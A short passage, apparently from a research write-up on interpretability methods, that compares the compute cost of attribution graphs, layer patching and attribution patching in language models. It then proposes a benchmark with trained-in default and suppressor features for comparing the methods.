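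With a trained dictionary, building a graph takes from seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it only once per model. Patching whole layers needs no dictionary and few runs. Testing all 18 layers of a model at ten positions takes 180 runs. Mueller and colleagues found exact patching of every connection too slow for the larger models in their benchmark. Attribution patching takes little compute at any level of detail, but the researcher should check its most important results with actual patches.

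No published study appears to test both methods on the same set of missing features. The study of injected thoughts in Gemma 3 came close, but it used patching only to check features it had already selected, so it doesn't show whether patching alone would have found them. A fairer test could follow the example of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. Researchers could train models to contain a known default and a known suppressor, then count how often each method ranks both near the top.
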